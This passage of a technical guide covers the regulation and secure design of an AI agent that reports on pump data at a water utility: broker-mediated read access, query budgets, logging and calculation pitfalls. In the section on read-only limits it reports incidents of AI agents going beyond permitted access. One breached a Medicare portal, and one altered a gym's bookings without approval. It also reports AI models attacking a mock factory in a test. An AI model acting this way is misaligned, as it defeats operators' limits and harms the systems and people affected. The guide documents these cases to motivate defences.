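| The agent sends live warnings that the supervisor has to act on | Probably high-risk: its purpose is now to prevent harm |
| The planner drops routine inspections and opens only the pumps that the agent names | Possibly high-risk, if a pump failure could hurt someone |
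| The agent stops pumps when it detects a dangerous condition | High-risk, and the utility's own rules forbid it |
| The agent ranks supervisors by how fast they respond to alarms | Possibly high-risk under another heading of Annex III, on employment |
| The member state has not identified the utility as a critical entity | Not high-risk under point 2, if the Commission's draft is right |

Only one of these changes gives the agent control of equipment. The others could result from a maintenance budget or a new reporting habit, so whoever classified the agent needs to hear about them.

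### Why the exemptions are little use

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise cover. The provider has to show that the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
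- performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching.

Under the European Commission's narrow interpretation of the exemptions, the morning report is more than a "preparatory task". Labelling data as more or less useful goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and the utility's agent does this when it picks one of six odd readings for the planner. Producing a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case goes beyond preparation, as when the agent writes that a bearing is wearing out. Splitting the agent into small modules would not help, because the Commission would also deny the exemption to parts of an agentic system that together serve a high-risk purpose.

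McCann FitzGerald expect the Article 6(3) exemptions to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than they allow. The utility should argue that its agent is not a safety component. If that argument fails, Article 6(3) is unlikely to exempt the agent.

### Dates and duties under the AI Act

The law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk duties for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027. This date does not depend on when technical standards are ready.

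A high-risk system already in service by then falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities, which could include a water utility run by a city, get no such permanent relief and, according to McCann FitzGerald, must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility may not keep the relief either, because it will probably replace its agent's language model every year or two, and it is unclear whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

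A provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure. For infrastructure uses, the provider can assess its own compliance without an outside body. National authorities supervise these systems. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for some systems built on general-purpose models, but not for those covered by point 2.

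Some duties apply even if the agent is not high-risk. The utility must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though it need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Legal 500 also notes that synthetic content has had to carry a machine-readable mark since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for generative systems already on the market. The utility should take legal advice on whether this covers a report that only its own staff read, or the monthly summary to the regulator.

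### NIS2

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cyber security law for essential services, applies whether or not the agent is high-risk. It covers suppliers and distributors of drinking water, generally those of medium size or larger, and critical entities of any size. Member states had to turn it into national law by October 2024. Many missed the deadline, and details differ between countries, so the utility has to check its own country's law.

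Under NIS2, the utility must manage the cyber risks to its systems, including those from suppliers. If a supplier hosts the language model, the utility has to assess that supplier's security before sending it pressure data. The directive does not require the data to stay on the premises, but national rules or the utility's licence may. Senior managers must approve and oversee the security measures, and they can be liable if the utility breaks the rules.

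The utility must also report significant incidents. It must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of one, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after that. If an attacker steals the agent's credentials and copies data from the historian, the utility then has a day to decide whether the theft could cause severe disruption or considerable damage. This is hard without a log of every query made with those credentials.

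### The same agent at a transmission operator

Suppose an American electricity transmission operator uses the same agent to report on line loadings, transformer temperatures and voltage excursions. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, including the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover security. The CIP standards have no separate category for AI, so the agent counts as software, and the operator has to classify the computer it runs on.

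Under NERC's central test, a device is a "BES Cyber Asset" (BES stands for bulk electric system) if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid depends on to operate reliably. The 15 minutes start when the device fails to do its job or does it wrongly, even if an attacker broke in months earlier.

The operator should go through each kind of failure:

- Loss: the server is down at 06:00. Planners miss a report, and nothing happens to the grid in the next quarter of an hour.
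- Degradation: the report contains a wrong voltage. The control room runs the grid from SCADA and does not use the report.
- Misuse: an attacker takes over the server. It holds only copies of data and has no connection through which to open a circuit breaker.

The agent therefore falls outside the definition, but it would probably be covered if it displayed overload warnings in the control room and staff relied on them to disconnect customers.

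This test considers only how quickly harm could follow, however severe slower harm might be. Suppose the agent calls a failing transformer healthy every morning for three weeks, and then the transformer burns out. The loss could be very expensive, but the agent would still fall outside the definition, so the operator needs its own rules for such errors.

NERC also tells operators to disregard redundancy in the affected equipment, so a device still falls under the definition even if a spare line could carry the load. The European Commission's draft is more lenient. It lets operators consider a backup that would prevent the harm.

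Even an agent that passes the 15-minute test can come under the standards because of its place on the network. CIP-005 requires an electronic security perimeter around the more important control systems. A computer on the network inside that perimeter must meet many of the same security requirements as those control systems, even if it could never affect the grid. Traffic may cross the perimeter only through controlled access points, and the operator must document a reason for each permitted connection and block all other traffic. A supplier's engineer who logs in from outside must connect through an intermediate system, using encryption and more than one proof of identity. It is much simpler to keep the agent outside the perimeter and send it copies of the data.

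CIP-010 covers changes to the protected systems. The operator records a baseline for each one: its operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Somebody has to authorise any change to the baseline and check that it has not weakened the system's security. With AI, this record can miss the most important change, because a supplier's model update can alter how a tool behaves without changing the baseline, as Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* explains. If the supplier hosts the model, the update may change nothing on the operator's own computers. Ampyx Cyber sells advice to utilities, but its point follows from what the baseline contains. An operator can address the problem by also recording the model version, the prompts, the data sources and the agent's permissions, including for agents outside the scope of CIP-010.

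### Protected information and the cloud

CIP-011 protects information that somebody could use to attack the control systems. A network diagram or a collection of network addresses usually counts, but a single device name or address without context does not. Most line loadings and temperatures are therefore not protected under this standard, although they may be confidential for other reasons. The agent's logs need more care because they can contain server names, addresses and error messages in one place.

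The operator may store protected information in the cloud. Since January 2024, the test in the standards has been whether someone can both obtain and use the information. If the supplier stores an encrypted file and only the operator has the key, the supplier's staff can obtain the file but cannot use it.

This solution does not work for a hosted language model, which has to process the text in readable form. The supplier's staff or systems may be able to obtain and use the information. The operator has three options: remove protected information before sending the text, authorise and control the supplier's access, or run the model on its own servers. Fu and Gabriel's assistant at the gas power plants runs on the premises, though the reason was site policy. The agent does not need protected information to write a daily report on temperatures and voltages, so removing it is usually the easiest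 choice.

In September 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves NERC's standards for the United States, proposed to approve new versions of most CIP standards, updated to accommodate virtual machines. Canadian provinces adopt the standards on their own timetables. An operator therefore has to check which version is in force in its jurisdiction.

### Nuclear plants

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out principles but no new requirements. The regulators advise developers to consider the consequences of a failure and how autonomous the AI is. An AI that acts alone on something dangerous needs far stronger evidence than one that helps an engineer search old records.

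The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued an AI strategy for 2023 to 2027, with a provisional scale that runs from AI that offers people insight to AI that operates without them. The monitoring agent would be near the bottom of that scale. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has tried out possible uses of AI with industry in a regulatory sandbox, where companies can discuss a design before they seek approval. In Britain, a plant's operator has to justify AI in its safety case, as it would any other technology.

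Safety-classified equipment, such as a reactor's shutdown system, has to work during an accident, for example when a pipe breaks or power fails. Engineers must therefore show that it responds predictably and independently of other systems. Nobody can yet show this for a language model. A report-writing agent doesn't need such proof as long as engineers assume nothing about it in the plant's safety case, which means the plant must be equally safe when the agent is wrong or switched off.

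But the agent can still affect safety-related work. US quality-assurance rules cover safety-related equipment and activities such as maintaining and testing it. Suppose a plant has to test an emergency pump every quarter, and the agent writes the record that the pump reached its required flow. The plant now relies on the agent, which is not safety equipment, to prove that safety equipment works. A calculation by validated software, checked by an engineer, would be a better basis for that record.

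US nuclear rules are changing. A presidential order of May 2025 requires the NRC to finish revising its regulations within 18 months, by November 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that an order of 29 September 2026 requires executive agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The new term covers the same technologies, so a plain monitoring agent may appear under it, and searches for federal rules should use both terms.

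### What state regulators want to know

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to inventory their AI and then report on it every six months, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. Officials want to know how each utility uses AI and what type it is, such as machine learning or generative AI. One official, Dennis DiBari, called the possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure "a new risk category". The commission will use the reports to decide what further rules it needs.

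An agent that falls outside both the "high-risk" label in Europe and the 15-minute test in the grid standards could therefore still belong in a New York inventory. The utility would also have to notice when suppliers add AI to products it already owns, or its next report would be out of date.

Connecticut may go further. In October 2026 Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman petitioned the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority to review utilities' use of AI, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*. They want details of each AI system, the level of human oversight and the protocols for its use, as well as information about outside suppliers and maintenance technology in power plants. The petition creates no duty for utilities until the authority acts on it, but a utility that has written down its agent's permissions,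 readers and suppliers could answer most of these questions from that record.

### Who answers for a report to the regulator

The utility is responsible for its monthly summary, even if the agent wrote all of it. The licence requires the utility to report, and software cannot hold a licence or pay a fine. A contract may let the utility recover money from the agent's supplier, but it does not transfer the duty to report.

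Air Canada made a related argument in a small consumer case in 2024. Its website chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The decision does not bind utility regulators, but they seem unlikely to be more forgiving about a statutory report.

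The person who signs a report may also face legal penalties personally. In the United States, the signatory of a wastewater discharge report certifies, under penalty of law, that the utility's system was designed to ensure that "qualified personnel properly gather and evaluate the information submitted". An agent is not qualified personnel, so if it gathers and evaluates the figures and nobody competent checks them, the signatory can hardly certify this honestly.

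Rules on inaccurate reports differ in how much fault they require. US nuclear operators must give the NRC information that is complete and accurate in all material respects, and an honest mistake can breach that duty. Criminal penalties for false statements usually require that somebody knew the statement was false. A manager who signs a summary containing an error that nobody could reasonably have found is therefore in a better legal position than one who signs knowing that the agent overlooked data gaps.

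At the fictional utility, the operations manager signs the monthly summary. When the agent leaves out the nine-hour gap at Station 31, the utility has failed to declare it, and the agent's mistake does not excuse that failure. Once someone finds the gap, the utility has to correct the summary. It should also check whether the agent left gaps out of earlier summaries.

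## Connecting the agent to operational data

The utility allows its agent to query a list of tags and forbids it to control any pump. How the utility connects the agent to the data largely determines whether these limits hold when the agent malfunctions or an attacker takes it over.

### Four ways to connect

The simplest design connects the agent directly to SCADA. The agent gets every value within seconds, and the utility needs little more than a network connection and a few days of an engineer's time. But SCADA also sends commands to pumps and valves. Even if the agent has a read-only account, an attacker who controls the agent's computer can look for weaknesses in the SCADA server.

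A laboratory test published by the consulting firm Booz Allen in October 2026 shows how much such an attacker could gain. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that AI models attacked a mock factory with real controllers and achieved all eight of the firm's objectives. One SCADA gateway, a server that links SCADA to the equipment, had open connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the models had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could send commands to those controllers and falsify what the operators saw on their screens. In one run, a model got from the network's perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

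Booz Allen had told the models to attack, and they paused for human approval before anything physical happened. The test therefore shows how far a hijacked agent could reach, not an agent disobeying its operators. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) calls the findings preliminary and reports that firewalls and network segmentation delayed or blocked some actions. Booz Allen sells security services, and it has not named the two models, which makes the result hard for others to check.

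With a read account on the live historian, the agent no longer needs to reach SCADA. The newest data is still less than a minute old, the records may go back years, and an account costs little. But engineers and operators use the same historian, and a badly designed query can slow it for everyone. A hijacked agent could copy every tag the account can read. The account also needs a permanent connection from the business network into OT, and an attacker could attack the historian server and whatever lies behind it through that connection.

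A third design puts a replica of the historian's data in the industrial DMZ. The historian sends new data out to the replica, so no computer outside the OT network needs to open a connection into it. The agent can query the replica only through the broker. A faulty agent can slow the replica but not the historian, and a hijacked one can read only the listed tags, within the broker's limits. The utility has to buy a server and probably a second historian licence, write the broker, and maintain all of it.

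The fourth design sends data one way to the business network. The strictest version uses a data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction. A scheduled export through a firewall is cheaper, but a configuration mistake can reopen the return path. The receiving side cannot request lost data, so a failed transfer may look like a broken transmitter. If the sender numbers each batch, software can distinguish the two, so the monthly summary does not list the wrong cause for a nine-hour gap like the one at Station 31.

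| Design | What a faulty agent can do | What a hijacked agent can do | Age of data | Detail | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection to SCADA | Slow the control room and the equipment's communications | Try to send commands and falsify screens | Seconds | Full, but often little history | Days of work |
| Read account on the live historian | Slow the historian for everyone | Copy all readable tags, attack the historian server | Under a minute | Everything the historian stores | Days of work, perhaps a licence |
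| Replica in the DMZ behind a broker | Slow the replica, up to the broker's limits | Copy the listed tags, attack the broker | A minute or so | What the historian sends | Months of work, a server, licences, upkeep |
| One-way transfer to the business network | Slow the copy | Copy everything sent, but not reach OT over this link | Minutes, or a day for a nightly file | What the sender chose, with no way to ask for more | Weeks of work, plus hardware for a diode |

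CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs that push data out of OT or pass it through a broker, without giving the AI system persistent inbound access, which could make it a lasting attack path into OT. They advise operators to send out only the data or summaries the AI needs. Where data must go on to the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers (intermediate stores between the networks). The last two designs in the table fit this advice. The agencies give no measurements to support their preference, but the reasoning depends only on which connections exist, so it holds however the model behaves.

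The fictional utility chooses the replica because data that is a minute old is fresh enough for a daily report, and the agent can still ask follow-up questions. The agent runs on the business network and sends requests into the DMZ, so traffic there goes both ways, and a strict reader of the guidance could object to this. The utility accepts it because the firewall between the DMZ and OT lets the historian send data out and blocks every connection in the other direction. A more cautious operator could put a data diode on that link and keep the broker.

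The replica receives one row per tag per minute, containing the lowest, highest and average value for that minute. An average alone could hide a problem. For example, if the pressure is 4 bar for 50 seconds and 1 bar for ten, the average is 3.5 bar. Anyone who needs the individual seconds has to ask an engineer with access to the live historian.

### Why a read-only instruction is not enough

The model may make changes even if the utility tells it only to read data. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, and incidents in 2026 support the warning.

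On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

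The task was about as harmless as writing a pump report, so the case is good evidence that an agent can go beyond the data it is allowed to see even when its task is harmless. We can't infer much from it about how often a commercial product would do the same, because this internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Nobody stopped the agent at the time. Information Age reports that OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of past runs, and notified the Australian authorities on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach. A utility should therefore keep its own record of what its agent reads, rather than depend on the supplier to notice a problem.

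The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discusses a smaller case, reported in the news, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had approved neither change. ASD names poorly enforced boundaries as one factor that makes such behaviour more likely.

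The utility should make it impossible for its agent to write to operational systems, even if the model tries. Several barriers work together:

- The agent has no tool that changes operational data.
- The broker accepts only requests to read.
- The broker's account on the replica has no right to change anything.
- The firewall blocks connections from the DMZ into OT.

An engineer can test these barriers by trying to write with the agent's own credentials. The instruction is still worth giving because it keeps the agent from wasting time on requests the broker will refuse, but the utility should not count it as a barrier.

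### How reading can disturb or expose the plant

With a direct connection, the agent may have to request each value from the equipment. Suppose SCADA contacts the utility's 40 stations in turn over a shared radio channel, and each exchange takes a quarter of a second. A full round then takes ten seconds. If the agent adds one request per station, the round takes 20 seconds, and the pressure readings on the operators' screens can be twice as old. Some older controllers also stop responding when they receive more requests than their designers expected.

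Many industrial protocols carry commands as well as readings. In Modbus, a common protocol from 1979, requests to read a pressure and requests to change a setting travel over the same connection, and the basic version does not check who sent them. A firewall that filters only by address and port number will let both through. InfoCom reports that most of the agents in the Booz Allen test acted on devices through the devices' own protocols. A filter that inspects every message can block write commands, but it has to recognise them for each make of controller. At the utility, the agent has no access to any industrial protocol and receives only rows from a database.

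Disclosure is harder to prevent because the agent needs data to work. A year of readings from 200 pumps is far more useful to an attacker than a single pressure reading. Attackers also use AI to choose targets. Help Net Security describes an intrusion that Dragos reported in May, in which commercial AI identified a water-sector management interface in Mexican government networks as a route towards OT. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

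The utility limits the agent's queries to the past 35 days, which covers the monthly summary. This slows an attacker but does not stop one who controls the agent for a year and copies the new data every night. The utility therefore also needs to notice unusual queries and should store the data behind old reports on a server the agent cannot read.

### Setting a query budget

At one value per second, 6,000 tags produce 6,000 × 86,400 = 518.4 million values a day, compared with 8.64 million at one per minute. A historian that stores only changes will hold fewer values, but engineers should plan for the full number because a query for regular intervals can still return a row for every interval.

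Suppose tests show that the replica can return 20,000 rows a second before the planners' charts become slow. The engineers allow the agent a quarter of this, or 5,000 rows a second. The following table shows how long the agent would need to read one day of data:

| Data | Rows | Time at 5,000 rows a second |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 tags, every second | 518.4 million | 28.8 hours |
| All 6,000 tags, every minute | 8.64 million | 29 minutes |
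| 800 tags, every second | 69.12 million | 3.8 hours |
| 800 tags, every minute | 1.152 million | 4 minutes |

The agent would need more than a day to read a day's data from every tag at full detail. The 20 figures depend on only 800 tags: the discharge pressure, flow, power and bearing temperature of each of the 200 pumps. The engineers add 400 tags for follow-up questions, bringing the list to 1,200, or 30 per station.

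The agent fetches the standard data with 40 requests, one per station. Each request returns 28,800 rows (20 tags × 1,440 minutes), so the engineers set the cap at 30,000 rows per request. They allow another 30 requests for follow-up questions. The nightly budget is then 70 requests and at most 2.1 million rows, and using all of it takes seven minutes at the agent's rate. The 30 follow-up requests are a guess, and the engineers should revise the number after a few nights when the agent has more gaps and excursions than usual to investigate.

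Suppose the agent has no budget and has an account on the live historian, which can also return 20,000 rows a second. It requests one station's 20 pump tags over 24 hours at one-second intervals. That is 1.73 million rows, which take the historian 86 seconds to return. The agent's software times out after 30 seconds and sends the same query again, while the historian keeps working on the abandoned one. After ten minutes, the agent has sent 20 queries for 34.6 million rows, and the historian has processed 12 million. Even if someone stops the agent then, the historian needs another 19 minutes to clear the backlog, and the operators' trend charts may be delayed.

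Retries also multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If the database driver tries each query three times, the tool calls the driver three times, and the model calls the tool five times, one question can produce 45 queries. ASD's ACSC describes a related scenario in which several agents keep replanning and handing each other unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources.

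The broker would reject the one-second request before running it, because it can calculate the number of rows from the tags, time window and interval. If the agent repeated permitted requests in a loop, it would run out after 30 follow-up requests and at most 900,000 rows. The 40 standard requests have a separate allowance, so the loop cannot use up the requests needed for the supervisor's 20 figures. The report should list any question that the agent could not answer.

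This works only if failed requests count towards the budget. The broker must also cancel a query in the database when the query times out, because if the broker only stopped waiting, the same backlog would remain.

### What the broker does with one request

To investigate the overnight gap at Station 17, the agent requests all 30 of the station's listed tags from 02:00 to 04:00, at one-minute intervals. The broker then works through these steps:

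1. It identifies the agent from its certificate and its credential for tonight's run.
2. It checks that every tag is on the list, that the time window lies within the past 35 days, and that the interval is at least one minute.
3. It calculates the size, 30 × 120 = 3,600 rows, compares it with the cap and the remaining budget, and sets a time limit of ten seconds.
4. It inserts the tags and times into a query that engineers wrote beforehand, and runs it on the replica.
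5. It logs the request and returns the rows with a request number, which the report can later use as part of a provenance link.

The broker runs only fixed queries written by engineers, never query text written by the model. A model can write a query in endless ways, and a check that misses one could let the agent read other tables or start a very slow search. With a fixed query, the broker has to check only tag names, times and an interval. If the agent needs to ask a kind of question the engineers did not foresee, they must first add a query for it.

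When the broker refuses a request, it gives a short reason, such as "interval too short", so the model can correct the request instead of repeating it. If the broker cannot write to its log, it refuses all requests, because otherwise the utility could not later reconstruct what the agent had read.

Each log entry contains:

- the request number and the times at which the request arrived, started and ended
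- the agent's identity, the run number, and the schedule, alarm or person that started the run
- the versions of the model, the prompt and the tag list
- the tags, time window and interval requested
- the decision and, for a refusal, the rule behind it
- the query that the broker ran
- the number of rows, the number of readings marked as poor quality, and a checksum of the result
- any errors or timeouts, and the number of earlier attempts
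- the computer that received the result

A checksum is a short code calculated from the data. If an engineer repeats the query a month later and gets a different checksum, the stored data has changed since the report.

ASD's ACSC advises against giving agents write access to logs, so the broker sends its entries to a separate server. At 70 requests a night, the log grows by about 25,000 entries a year, which is small enough for the utility to keep for as long as the regulator may ask questions. The agencies also recommend recording the agent's internal steps, but warn that these logs are large and often repetitive. The utility can store them separately and delete them sooner.

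The broker can have faults, and an attacker may target it, so it should be a small, single-purpose program. Its database account should cover only the 1,200 tags the agent may read. A mistake in the broker's checks would then expose no other tags.

### Identity, credentials and zero trust

Many industrial networks trust any computer that is already inside. Under zero trust, systems keep verifying users, devices and communications, because an attacker may be inside as well. ExecutiveGov reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has recommended this approach for OT in defence and national security. In April 2026, CISA and several federal departments issued zero-trust guidance for OT, with identity and access controls among its priorities. The NSA did not write its advice mainly for water utilities, and many old controllers cannot verify identities, but a utility can still apply zero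 trust at the broker, because every request has to pass through it.

The agent needs its own identity. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to log the AI under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. If the agent used the maintenance planner's account, nobody could tell from the log which of them had copied a month of pressure data. ASD's ACSC recommends giving each agent its own keys or certificates, keeping a register of approved agents, and denying access to any agent not on it.

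Credentials should expire when the job ends. At 05:15 the scheduler obtains a credential for the night's run that is valid until 06:00, so a thief who finds it in a file at noon cannot use it. The agent's software attaches the credential to each request but keeps it out of the text the model processes, so the model cannot copy it into a report.

The broker has to check permissions at every request. If a supervisor withdraws access to Station 12 at 05:30, a request at 05:31 must fail. In a fictional scenario from ASD's ACSC, a customer-support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up. An attacker who has compromised one of the agent's components uses those permissions to reach account-management functions.

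People can also misuse an agent's permissions. Suppose a contractor who is allowed to see only Station 12's data types a question about Station 31. The agent is allowed to read data from both stations, so it could reveal Station 31's data to the contractor. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. When a person types a question, the broker should check that person's permissions as well as the agent's, and return only data that both are allowed to see.

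### Outbound traffic and where the model runs

The agent's server needs to reach only the broker, the language model, the identity and log services, and the server that delivers the report. The firewall should block all other destinations, including web search and software downloads. Code that the model writes should run in an isolated environment with no network access. These limits also make it harder for a prompt injection to cause the agent to send data elsewhere.

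CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend tracking outbound data by device and identity and scanning prompts and outputs for sensitive content. ASD's ACSC also says that sending traffic out of the network may need human approval. Staff could not approve every call to a cloud model around the clock, so the utility should require approval for each new destination instead.

If the model runs in the cloud, one outbound path must stay open, and everything the model processes leaves through it. The supplier provides the hardware and usually a choice of stronger models, but the morning report depends on an internet connection and on the supplier's decisions. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models hosted by outside parties. They note that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government. They also warn that if a supplier trains a model on pressure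 or flow readings, traces of those readings may remain in the model long after the readings themselves would have lost their value.

A contract for a cloud model should forbid the supplier from training on the utility's data, and specify where the data will be stored and when the supplier must delete it. The law or the utility's licence may further restrict where the data can be stored.

A local model keeps the data on the utility's premises and lets the utility decide when to change versions. But the utility has to buy suitable hardware and find staff to maintain it, and a model that fits on one server may be weaker than the best hosted ones.

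As a compromise, code on the utility's own server can do the calculations and send only the results to a cloud model, with labels such as "Station A, Pump 4" in place of real names. Ordinary software then puts the names back into the finished report. The labels have to show which pumps share a station, or the model could not investigate a gap like the one at Station 17. This arrangement reduces what the supplier learns, though someone who knows the area might still recognise the largest station by its flow.

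The utility should try a local model first. The report is much the same every morning, so the utility may not need the strongest model available, and a few extra minutes of computing do no harm. If the local model fails tests that a hosted model passes, the utility can use the hosted model and send it only the results it needs.

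## Getting the queries and calculations right

A language model can report a wrong number in a fluent sentence, wherever it runs. The query broker limits what the agent can read, but it cannot check whether the agent queried the right tag or calculated the result correctly.

### One figure from question to report

Suppose one of the utility's 20 figures is the electricity that Station 8 uses to pump a cubic metre of water. The maintenance planner watches it because a worn pump needs more electricity to move the same amount of water. Yesterday the station used 2,000 kWh to pump 10,000 cubic metres, so the correct figure is 0.200 kWh per cubic metre.

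To get there, the agent has to find the flow and power tags, fetch both for the same day, leave out bad readings, turn flow into a volume and power into energy, and divide. Each row of this table contains one mistake along the way:

| Mistake | What happens | Reported kWh per m³ |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.200 |
| Wrong tag | The agent reads the target flow, a constant 125 L/s, instead of the measured flow | 0.185 |
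| Wrong unit | The power tag is in kVA, which runs higher than kW for a pump motor, and the agent treats it as kW | 0.235 |
| Clock change | On the day the clocks go back, the energy covers 25 hours and the volume only 24 | 0.208 |
| Ignored quality flag | A faulty flow meter sends zeros for two hours, marked as bad, and the agent counts them | 0.218 |
| Gap filled by interpolation | Power data is missing for four busy hours, and software draws a straight line across the gap | 0.184 |
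| Wrong aggregation | In one hour, the agent gives every stored flow value the same weight | 0.195 |
| Cause asserted from a correlation | The agent adds that energy use rose "because a bearing is wearing out" | 0.200, with a wrong explanation |

If the station normally runs between 0.18 and 0.24, the supervisor has no reason to question any of these figures. But a crew could open a healthy pump because of the 0.235 figure, or the supervisor could miss a worn one because of the 0.184.

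An agent can easily confuse tags with similar names. The measured flow might be called ST08_P2_FLOW_PV and the target ST08_P2_FLOW_SP, and both usually show similar numbers. Units can also be wrong, because the unit in a historian is often just a label that somebody typed years ago.

Many data historians store times in UTC and convert them for display. In a central European summer, an agent that asks for "yesterday" in UTC gets the period from 02:00 to 02:00 local time. When the clocks go back in autumn, the hour from 02:00 to 03:00 happens twice, so a report of low pressure at 02:30 could refer to either hour. The utility's scheduler should work out the start and end of each reporting period in UTC once and pass the same two times to every query.

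Interpolation can be reasonable for a reservoir level over five minutes, because the level changes slowly. But a pump can stop and restart within a gap, and a straight line would show it running throughout. Interpolation can also hide the gap itself. If software had filled the nine missing hours at Station 31 before the agent counted the data gaps, the agent would have found none.

The mistaken cause is harder to detect because every number in the sentence may be right. Bearing temperature and energy use can rise together because a half-closed valve makes the pump work against higher pressure. To support a claim that the pump is worn, the agent would have to show that it now draws more power than last month at the same flow and pressure. Without that comparison, the agent should write only that both values rose.

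### Why a plain average can be far off

Data historians that store only changes keep more values when readings fluctuate. For example, the flow barely changes while one pump runs steadily, so the historian stores few values. When a second pump starts, the flow fluctuates and the historian stores a value about every minute.

Take one hour at Station 8. The flow is 100 L/s for 50 minutes, which the historian stores as 2 values. It then fluctuates around 200 L/s for 10 minutes, stored as 10 values. The plain mean treats all 12 values alike:

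(2 × 100 + 10 × 200) ÷ 12 = 183.3 L/s

The time-weighted mean multiplies each value by the time for which it applied, adds the products and divides by the total time:

(50 × 100 + 10 × 200) ÷ 60 = 116.7 L/s

The time-weighted mean is correct and gives 420 cubic metres for the hour. The plain mean gives 660, which is 57% too much. Every stored value is accurate, and a database's ordinary averaging function returns the plain mean, 183.3, without warning. The two means agree in a steady hour, so a test on a quiet day would not reveal the mistake.

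Time-weighting also requires a rule for what happened between two stored values. A pump's on/off status keeps its value until the next change, whereas a reservoir level moves gradually. Engineers have to record which rule applies to each tag.

The fictional utility's replica holds one row per tag per minute. A plain mean of the minute averages is therefore correct if no minute is missing and the program that fills the replica weighted the values by time. The agent can still choose the wrong column, such as each minute's average instead of its lowest value when it looks for pressure excursions.

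Ratios cause a similar problem. Suppose one pump moves 900 cubic metres at 0.18 kWh per cubic metre and another moves 100 at 0.38. The mean of the two ratios is 0.28, but together the pumps used 200 kWh to move 1,000 cubic metres, or 0.20 kWh per cubic metre. The agent has to add up the energy and the volume before dividing.

### Three ways to ask for a figure

The utility can let the model write its own database queries, fill values into approved query templates, or choose from a catalogue of named calculations that engineers have written and tested.

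| | Model writes the query | Model fills in a template | Model picks a named calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | New code that combines flow and power at Station 8 | These tags, from 00:00 to 24:00, every minute | Energy per cubic metre, Station 8, 6 October |
| What the model decides | Everything | Tags, times and interval, then what to do with the rows | Calculation, station and day |
| Questions it can answer | Any that the data can answer | Any that the permitted rows can answer | Only those that engineers foresaw |
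| What a checker has to read | New code every time | A few values, plus any later calculation | Three values, since the code has already passed its tests |
| Mistakes that remain | All those at Station 8 | Wrong tag or time, and mistakes in the later calculation | Wrong choice, or an engineer's mistake repeated every morning |

The best evidence on this choice comes from *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a set of 141 maintenance questions about four chillers and two air-handling units in a data centre. Language models answered them using tools to read sensor data, failure records and work orders. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks when it chose its steps as it went, and 38% when it had to plan them all first. Code that the model wrote failed to run more often than ready-made tools did. But only the agent for work orders wrote its own code, so part of that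 difference may be due to harder tasks.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, used 139 of these questions to compare ways of reaching the data. They moved the data into a graph database, which stores equipment, sensors and events as linked records. GPT-4 had scored 65% with tools that read documents, and it scored 82% when it wrote queries for the graph database. Ready-made handlers with no language model scored 99%.

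These figures overstate the advantage of the alternatives. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, whose company develops the graph database, wrote the handlers for these types of question, and 53 of the 139 answers came from knowledge built into the handlers, without a database query. The gain from model-written queries is also smaller under the scoring rules of Patel and colleagues. By those rules, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 with the graph database, compared with a published 0.65 with documents, and a different model did the grading. All these results come from a single run. They support only the claim that ready-made calculations work very well for questions that engineers foresaw, and that a well-organised database probably helps with the others.

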